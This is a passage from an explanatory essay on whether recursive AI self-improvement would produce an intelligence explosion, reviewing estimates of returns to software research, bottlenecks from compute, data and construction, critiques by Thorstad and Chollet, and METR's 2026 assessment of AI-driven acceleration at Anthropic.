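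Chollet denies that real-world complex systems compound. For a machine that improves itself with a fixed stock of chips, linear progress means an *r* of 1/2, and the stagnation in his 2012 model means an *r* that falls to zero. If *r* were between 1/2 and 1, both he and the people who expect an explosion would be wrong. At *r* = 0.8, for example, output grows with the fourth power of time. It multiplies by about sixteen each time the elapsed time doubles, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

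### Estimating *r* for software

Economists usually write the growth model in a form that separates two reasons for diminishing returns. If R is current research effort, the percentage growth rate of V is proportional to R^λ/V^β. The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers working at the same time duplicate or obstruct one another's work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If software does the research, R is proportional to V, so the growth rate is proportional to V^(λ−β). The growth rate then rises with V only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

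*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies this model to several kinds of program. The best data come from Stockfish, a chess engine whose developers record how many Elo points each update adds. Epoch AI converted those points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. It measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The estimated *r* is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which puts it only just over one standard error below 1.

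The median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solver are all above 1, but each rests on a single average growth rate, and none is statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess figure and doesn't think the evidence strongly supports an explosion from software alone. However, chess programmers may face a different supply of ideas from people who build language models.

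Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used these estimates in a report for Forethought in March 2025. They considered a future in which AI fully automates AI research while the number of chips stays fixed, and argued that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate. They defined *r* in the same way. An improvement counted as a "doubling" of software if it was as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.

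In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) reached their central estimate by making five adjustments to Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for the efficiency of training vision models | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
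| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger machines arrive for which to invent new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

They assumed that *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6, within a factor of three of 1.2, and spread the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale. This gives a chance of about 58 percent that *r* starts above 1.

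The table shows how much judgement goes into the figure of 1.2. The first adjustment doubles *r*. Davidson and Houlden cite small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5, and they settle on 2. If the later adjustments stay the same in proportion, 1.7 would give a final *r* of about 1.0 and 2.5 would give 1.5. Leaving out the adjustment would give 0.6. Whether the estimate points to an explosion or a fizzle therefore depends on how gains in training efficiency are converted into gains in research ability, and there is little direct evidence for that conversion.

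The data also have problems. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a kind of connection that researchers had developed for computer vision. When Ho and Whitfill instead used OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power since late 2022, inputs grew at a rate of about 1.15 a year on their weighting, and software efficiency at 1.1. That puts *r* at roughly 0.96, and allowing for a fixed supply of chips would cut it to about a third. But this method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would raise the estimate.

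Estimates of output are no more reliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and that a few changes that help mainly in very large training runs may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not keep getting gains from such changes. Davidson and Houlden's cut from 3 to 1.7 is meant to account for this, but nobody knows whether it is large enough.

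### How fast and how far

Even if *r* is above 1, the explosion could take months or centuries. Davidson and Houlden therefore simulated what happens after AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Besides *r*, they needed estimates of three other quantities.

One factor is how much faster software improves as soon as the machines take over. The company would have 900 times as much mental labour but no more chips for experiments, and too many researchers at once get in one another's way. In a simple economic model, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by 30^0.3, or 2.8, for a combined factor of about 15. Five AI researchers interviewed about the same scenario gave answers equivalent to about 10. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2 to 32 with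 a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

They also use a parameter, *p*, for how strongly the pace of progress responds to extra labour. At their median of 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers overnight would raise the pace by only 23 percent. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling is about 3 percent shorter than the one before, compared with 11 percent in the simplest model. A low *p* doesn't change the threshold at *r* = 1, but it makes the acceleration above it and the slowdown below it more gradual.

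The last estimate is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden put a person's learning up to the age of 30 at the equivalent of about 10^24 computing operations, and assume that the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 to train. On those figures, training would have to become about 10,000 times more efficient to match human learning. They then guess how far people are from the best possible learner, given that human brains receive little data for their size, spend much of the day on other things, and send signals slowly. They allow for a total improvement of between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This is the least certain number in the model, because several of the guesses span a factor of ten or more and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty.

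In the simulations, software alone has about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress, at the recent overall pace, into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden think compressing thirty years into one would need a radically new approach. Allowing for the time it takes to retrain each new model hardly changes the results.

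They estimate that software had been doubling every three months. An eightfold speed-up would make it double about every 11 days, or 32 times a year. They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power, so eight software doublings equal one year of overall progress. The next table shows how much *r* matters, using their formula with *p* at 0.3, *r* held constant and no limit on software. The results are an independent calculation, not theirs.

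| *r* | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.1 | 6.0 |
| 1.2 | No finite value (infinite after 11 months) |

Three years of progress in one therefore requires no acceleration. The initial jump alone would give four years of progress in one, and an *r* of 0.9 reduces that only to three. A sceptic could accept the 60 percent forecast and still deny that self-improvement explodes. The forecast of ten years in one does depend on the feedback. The formula gives that result if *r* is 1.2 but not if it is 1.0, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates.

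The infinity in the bottom row is also why Davidson and Houlden let *r* fall as software improves. They subtract the same amount from *r* each time software doubles, so that it reaches zero at the limit. Progress then accelerates only until *r* has fallen to 1. If *r* starts at 1.2, that happens a sixth of the way to the limit, measured in doublings. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, software improves about seventyfold before progress starts to slow. A higher starting *r* makes the explosion faster and also longer, with acceleration lasting 72 percent of the way if *r* starts at 3.6.

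The decline may not be linear. *r* could drop early if the best ideas go first, or rise for a while if a new approach opens up a fresh supply of them. Ho and Whitfill's more basic worry is that economists devised the model for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and here it has to cover growth by orders of magnitude. The model has no hard limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it allows almost any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries have to wait for others. It also treats a smarter AI as equivalent to some number of copies of the old one, but even an unlimited supply of GPT-2s would not get much research done. Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments, such as giving researchers random amounts of computing power and comparing what they invent.

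### Thorstad's case against the explosion

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the assumptions about growth. The claim he disputes is also a strong one, since it requires a long period of accelerating growth that leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

He argues that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones are gone. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in America in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so new researchers of a different kind cannot escape it, and that even a small decline in yield compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

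All of that can be true in an explosion. When *r* is 1.2, each doubling of software takes 1.78 times as much effort as the last, so ideas quickly get harder to find. But each doubling also doubles the effort available, which more than covers the increase. Transistor counts are a stronger example, since research productivity fell 18-fold while density doubled about five times for every doubling of effort. To show that progress would slow, Thorstad would have to show that difficulty grows faster than the research capacity that each improvement adds. That may well be true of drug research, but his evidence does not settle whether it is true of software.

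Thorstad also argues from chess and weather forecasting, where exponentially growing computing power has brought linear gains. If intelligence follows the same pattern, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth would require it to grow faster still. Thorstad anticipates the reply that such scores track intelligence poorly, and invites his opponents to supply a better measure that can still support their argument. Davidson and Houlden's measure is an attempt at one. It counts an improvement by how much research it adds, so intelligence no longer appears in the equations. But the difficulty returns when they use a factor of 2 to convert training efficiency into research ability, because Thorstad says nobody has established that sort of link.

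He also discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* calculates how fast an AI's intelligence grows by dividing the effort put into improving it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant and effort rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, where I is intelligence. Bostrom bases this assumption on the steady doubling of computing capacity under what he takes to be roughly constant effort.

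Thorstad replies that effort rose 18-fold, so it was nowhere near constant. He is right, but the correction makes less difference than he suggests. Density doubled five times for each doubling of effort, so effort rose as the fifth root of density. Recalcitrance, measured per extra transistor, then falls as 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I, which still gives an explosion in Bostrom's equation. Thorstad's other objection is more damaging. Transistors are not intelligence, so their history is weak evidence of how recalcitrant intelligence is.

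Thorstad thinks that in some of his other reasons, Bostrom reads too much into ordinary improvements. For example, an AI might absorb the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has it. Thorstad thinks other reasons, such as the possibility that one clever insight produces superintelligence, only restate the hope of an explosion. These criticisms are fair given the evidence in 2014, when nobody had estimated *r* for software.

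Two further arguments concern limits. The first is that if a tenth of the steps in a process cannot speed up, the whole process will never run more than ten times as fast, and mines, factories and power stations are hard to speed up. The second is that transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. An explosion in software alone needs neither smaller transistors nor new plants, but it does need computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the ability to replace that computing power with mental labour as a separate condition for an explosion. Even a tenfold limit would allow ten years of progress in one, an outcome to which Davidson and Houlden give a 20 percent chance. Yudkowsky adds that an intelligent agent looks for ways round an obstacle, unlike a heap of uranium, which will not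 push out the rod that is damping it.

Thorstad's best argument is about how long the growth has to last. He writes that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and this growth is extraordinary. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and twenty years with a doubling every two years. In Bostrom's model it takes just under 18 months. Chalmers's looser definition counts decades as rapid, so the twenty-year case could qualify as an explosion, and some of the disagreement is about what "explosion" means. But on any definition the growth must continue through many doublings, and evidence that *r* is above 1 today is only evidence about the next few.

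His example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model, fitted to the accelerating past growth, predicted that population would reach infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, and there are a little over 8 billion people. Growth slowed because people began to have fewer children, not because food ran out, and nobody could have inferred their reasons from the earlier curve.

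## Bottlenecks outside the improving system

World population stopped following its earlier growth curve because of decisions that no growth equation included. Chollet expects something similar to happen to every self-improving system. His 2017 essay says that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts "inevitably start acting as bottlenecks", and that "antagonistic processes" arise and suppress the improvement. He compared tuning a brain to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory, which doesn't make the rest of the line produce more. He also thought that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them.

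In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky answers the point about coordination with his usual comparison, that coordination did not stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. This does not settle what happens beyond human size. Bottlenecks are a more serious objection because a single slow part is enough to create one.

### Amdahl's law and two guesses

Computer engineers have a formula for the effect of slow parts, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of a job's running time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

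1/((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s is, this never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

The formula helps to interpret two of Yudkowsky's guesses. Chollet had written that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. In reply, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose minds run as software, 1,000 times as fast as ordinary ones. They have computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that they might make progress 50 times as fast, and that giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress at most 5 times.

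If s is 1,000, a 50-fold gain means that about 2 percent of the work has not sped up, and a 5-fold gain means that about 20 percent has not. Progress would then be 53 times as fast with infinitely fast researchers and 5 times as fast with infinitely fast computers. A ceiling of 53 does little to support a sceptic's case, because it would still allow half a century of progress in a year.

If research is a fixed list of tasks, the two guesses conflict, because one implies that 98 percent of the time goes into thinking and the other that as much as 80 percent goes into computing. Yudkowsky's explanation of his guess removes the conflict, since he expected the fast researchers to choose smaller experiments, which finish sooner and need less computing power. Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, so it is a poor guide to researchers who can redesign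 their work around whatever is scarce.

### How far thinking can replace computing

Economists describe this kind of redesign with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will use σ percent more computing per researcher. The standard formula for research output, with L for research labour and K for computing power, is

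F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on computing. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table holds computing power at 1, sets γ at one half, and gives the pace of research as labour grows.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
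| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

When σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the fixed amount of computing power limits the maximum pace. When σ is above 1, the labour term grows without limit. If σ is only slightly below 1, the maximum is still high. At σ = 0.9, it is 512 times the original pace.

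The ceiling also depends on the weight γ. In an online comment, Whitfill cites a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research in 2024. Using those spending shares would lower the ceiling at σ = 0.7 from about 5 to about 3.4.

### Two estimates from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale work out what an explosion requires when the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, the returns parameter *r* must exceed 1, as it would if labour were the only input. If σ equals 1, *r* must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when the weights are equal. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if improvements get *easier* to find as software gets better. A constant staff of human researchers could then set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

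Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to pay in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Treating computing power itself as the input gives a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace it. When the input is instead the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

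The results differ because the largest models grew so quickly. Each unit of computing became cheaper, but the cost of an experiment on the scale of the latest model rose faster than wages.

Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing power for research, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant in the version of the model meant to measure its effect. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated computing prices differently, though with equal weights the ceiling would still be about 325 times the original pace. Whitfill has also accepted that σ could fall over time, so that an explosion starts and then fizzles.

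### Computing power for experiments

The case for a low ceiling starts from the fact that AI researchers usually have to train a model to learn whether an idea works. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's version of the argument, which estimates how far software could improve before bottlenecks stop it. Nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so Epoch AI used the value for American manufacturing, about 0.7, and concluded that an explosion would stop before software became ten times as efficient. Economists' estimates of σ for other industries imply ceilings between about 2-fold and 100-fold.

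Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, doubts that a figure from manufacturing applies. Economists estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. A comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of the reply, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a world in which the only computer is a man with an abacus. By the same reasoning, researchers there would conclude that modern chips could speed up AI progress only about fourfold.

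Davidson also argues that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips does not. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. But the number of these the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips, and Davidson sees no sign that algorithmic progress slowed. If σ were close to zero for such experiments, progress should have slowed a lot.

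Researchers can also learn much from small experiments. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Better researchers would choose better experiments and stop the hopeless ones early. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Estimates based on the number of workers leave out these gains from better researchers.

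Davidson concludes that the ceiling is probably above 30, partly because he judged, after talking to AI researchers, that anything below 10 is implausible. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He put the chance of a hundred-thousandfold gain in effective training power within a year, without more hardware, at only 10 to 40 percent.

### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

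Davidson's point about the past decade assumes that algorithms improved independently of the growth in computing power, but much of the improvement may have depended on that growth. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of research by MIT FutureTech, reports that most of the gain in training efficiency over the last decade came from a few innovations whose benefits increase with computing power.

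The Transformer is the main example of an algorithm that saves more computing power as training runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that it needs about 6 times less computing power than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, for a training run of 10^15 operations, and 28 times less at 10^17. The researchers estimate a 91-fold saving for runs of the size used when the Transformer appeared in 2017. They also estimate that all improvements together made training 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, but only 155 times as efficient for runs held at 10^18 operations. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months as computing power grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months without that growth. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer.

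A slowdown of this size could halve *r*. Davidson accepts that this might block a software explosion. His central estimate with Houlden already allows for most of this effect, but a full halving would lower it from 1.2 to about 1.06, barely enough for an explosion.

Automated researchers would also have to recognise such ideas in small experiments. The Transformer's sixfold saving in computing power would stand out even in a tiny run. But the Chinchilla rule, which governs how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, brings almost no gain over the previous rule at 10^20 operations, even though it reduces the computing power needed by a factor of ten or more in the largest runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by researchers from the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop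 and validate.

The history could also support an explosion, however. If each new scale of computing opens up its own supply of ideas, an explosion that began on much larger machines than today's might find many ideas that nobody has looked for. Forethought therefore treats dependence on scale as a possible argument for either side. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss what the problem means for automated researchers with small budgets for experiments. They note that AI companies hold the data needed to settle such questions, and discuss the case for publishing it.

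### Training time

The largest training runs take months. If every new generation of AI has to wait that long, faster thinking saves little time between generations.

Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. In the Forethought report on automation, Eth and Davidson consider a two-month run and a 30-fold gain in efficiency. The developers could make the next run a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. If they did this every time, the runs would last 2 months, 20 days, 7 days and so on, and take three months in total. Shortening the runs would use about a third of each gain, measured in doublings.

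The example assumes that researchers don't run out of ideas and can find another 30-fold gain every time. But training time does not impose a separate limit. *Will the need to retrain AI models from scratch* reaches a similar conclusion from a simple theoretical model, in which retraining makes progress accelerate more gradually but doesn't stop the acceleration.

### Data from people and the real world

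In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), Davidson sees two main ways a shortage of data could slow a software explosion.

One bottleneck is data, which AI companies now improve largely by drawing on what people already know. They filter out bad text, pay experts to demonstrate their work, and build exercises from existing software. Once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. Davidson expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

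He calls the other bottleneck a "paradigm tax". A model learns to use the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist yet, so the AI may understand its own invention less well than the old technique. It could write the missing material itself, but today's models learn so inefficiently that a few papers would not be enough.

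Davidson argues that these handicaps would slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they affect every step about equally. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 8, 4 and 2 months. If missing data adds 50 percent to each, they take 12, 6 and 3 months, and progress still speeds up. But this assumes the handicap stays the same. If missing data instead multiplied the times by 1, 2 and 4, each step would take 8 months and progress would not accelerate. Davidson expects the handicap to stay constant or shrink, chiefly because better learning methods would reduce the need for data, but he has no measurements of it. He would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

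A system trained to do AI research may have no experience of jobs outside the data centre, such as nursing or plumbing. Davidson argues that a learning method can transfer even when the knowledge gained with it does not. AlphaZero had to learn chess and Go separately, but it used the same method for both. If an AI discovered a way to learn as efficiently as a person does, 1,000 people in each occupation could record their work for four months and provide more than 300 years of experience in that occupation.

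Such a method does not yet exist. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, says that finding one will probably take new paradigms. Davidson is optimistic largely because people can already learn from little data. That is good evidence that an efficient method is possible, but not that a year of software research would find it. He is also unsure how much the efficiency of language models' training has improved so far. Recordings also cover only what people already do, so they cannot include the ten-year effects of a drug that a machine has just designed.

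### When people push back

Companies may also refuse to share their data, because it often gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson notes that the winning sales pitch for business AI today is "we will never train on your data". He expects AI companies to offer very high prices for the data, or to train a private model that only its owner can use. Once one firm in a competitive industry accepts, its rivals will find it hard to keep refusing. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in such industries within a year of a software explosion.

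These refusals are a human version of Chollet's antagonistic processes. Employees may resist their own replacement, and governments may restrict what AI companies do. Eth and Davidson compare this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments imposed lockdowns as infections rose and lifted them as infections fell. People could similarly hold growth close to a steady exponential rate by putting up barriers whenever AI progress seemed too fast and removing them whenever it seemed too slow, even though *r* would be very unlikely to equal 1 by chance.

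An explosion could realistically fail this way, but that is far from inevitable. People would have to notice the acceleration in time and agree to slow it. During a software explosion, much of the change would happen inside a few companies' data centres.

### Factories and the widening loop

A software explosion can proceed for a while without new mines, power stations and chip factories, but it would eventually run out of possible improvements on existing chips, and it is unclear how soon. One estimate of how far AI could surpass the human brain's efficiency relies on the Chinchilla rule. Tillman doubts the estimate because that rule implies that the ideal learner would have a brain the size of a honeybee's and study for a million years.

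People who expect an explosion reply that the machines could go on to improve the factories. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe an intelligence explosion followed by a technology explosion and then an industrial one. They argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that if better software is not enough, AI could also design better chips and eventually run the whole process of making them. They expect these wider feedback loops to start more gradually, but think they could become very fast and that effective computing power could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

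Yudkowsky had made the same reply to Chollet humorously, imagining a chimpanzee who asks why anyone would imagine a "superchimp" whose economy grows faster than the supply of chimpanzee food. Humans took up farming instead of waiting for the forest to produce more fruit.

A self-improving system that includes more of the production process has fewer bottlenecks outside it but more slow steps inside it. Suppose designing a new generation of chips takes one month and building the factories takes 35. Designers who think 1,000 times as fast would shorten the cycle from 36 months to just over 35. For progress to accelerate, the machines must also build factories faster. If each generation of factories takes 20 percent less time to build than the last, the construction times are 35 months, 28 months, about 22 months and so on, and even an endless series of them would add up to less than 15 years.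 That growth would be explosive in form, but people would have years to respond. It would also stop accelerating once construction reached some minimum time, such as the time concrete needs to set.

The speed of a wider loop therefore depends on construction times, and nobody has yet seen machines control construction from start to finish. As Yudkowsky says, the growth of the human economy shows that people can get round bottlenecks, but many of these took centuries to get round. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that self-improvement is real and expects AI tools to bring a year or more of rapid progress, but argues that self-improvement does not lead to a fast take-off.

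### What the "self" includes

Salvaggio (2026) asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what the "self" in self-improvement is. If it is a model, its chips, its data and the people who judge its work are outside it. If it includes all of these, few bottlenecks remain outside, but what improves is then an industrial civilisation rather than a program rewriting itself, and Chollet said that civilisation had been improving itself all along. People who answer Chollet by pointing to widening loops therefore accept much of his situational thesis and dispute only his conclusion about speed.

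Salvaggio is most concerned with the signal used to judge whether a change to a system is an improvement. Many recent gains in mathematics and programming come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as whether a proof is valid. But there is no simple test for whether a research question is worth asking. He compares a closed loop without new information to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which soon produces only noise.

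He cites a 2026 experiment in which AI agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The agents had to design, run and evaluate their own experiments, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software they needed but did badly at the rest. They made poor use of feedback and kept following approaches that had plainly failed.

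The experiment tested particular agents in a year of rapid progress, so it is weak evidence about what later agents will be able to do. It does identify judgement as a part of research that faster computers and more copies do not automatically improve, since a thousand copies with the same poor judgement may all pursue the same bad idea. If people had to supply that judgement at their present speed, and it took up 2 percent of research time, Amdahl's law would limit research to 50 times its present pace. At 20 percent, the limit would be five times.

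## How strongly AI is speeding up AI research

Agents with poor judgement can still help researchers whose judgement is better, and by autumn 2026 the leading AI companies were doing much of their work this way. Outsiders find it hard to tell how much this speeds those companies up. The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

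### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A METR team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team did not ask to try unreleased models but received their scores and the dates on which most employees could first use them. Those models may already be helping to build their successors, but someone who follows only public launches would miss them.

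The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, though other methods of analysis gave different results.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
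| Alternative analyses of AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. AECI may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic also seems to have progressed fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster.

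AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower finding covers tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result, and the team was unsure how far it applies to messier work.

Readers cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

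The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the redacted evidence strengthens the case. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he takes METR to be implying that the benchmark figures are only the part of the argument it was allowed to publish. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Outsiders can't give it much weight either way.

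Mowshowitz's argument about the unreleased models is stronger. He says the public models alone could be explained by a single jump in Anthropic's progress, with Claude Mythos, and no change in pace otherwise. The internal models released to staff since then are too capable to fit that explanation, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The researchers' expectations are therefore unlikely to have biased the result upward.

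### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, so the 80 percent is best read as METR's judgement after weighing their conflicting accounts.

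In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, the company as a whole might be moving only about twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, if about half of the work behind a new model became 12 times as fast and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, didn't change, the whole would go 1.8 times as fast. Some of the extra speed also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas.

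Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a July post listed among METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate also concerns individual productivity and gives little indication of how soon the next model will be ready.

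A better measure would be the share of research that AI does largely by itself. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which Hinton and Bengio wrote with others, including scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, collects what the companies have disclosed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. In September OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

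The rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months is steep, but it cannot explain a doubled pace of research on its own. If AI did that 26 percent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain would have to come from the other 74 percent, where people work closely with AI. This agrees with METR's finding at Anthropic that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life".

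Two figures are also too few for a forecast. A straight line through them reaches 100 percent in late 2027. This is close to Benjamin Todd's forecast, quoted by Mowshowitz, that AI research will plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. An S-curve through them passes 90 percent in January 2027. The last few percent could take far longer than either curve implies if they are the parts that need judgement.

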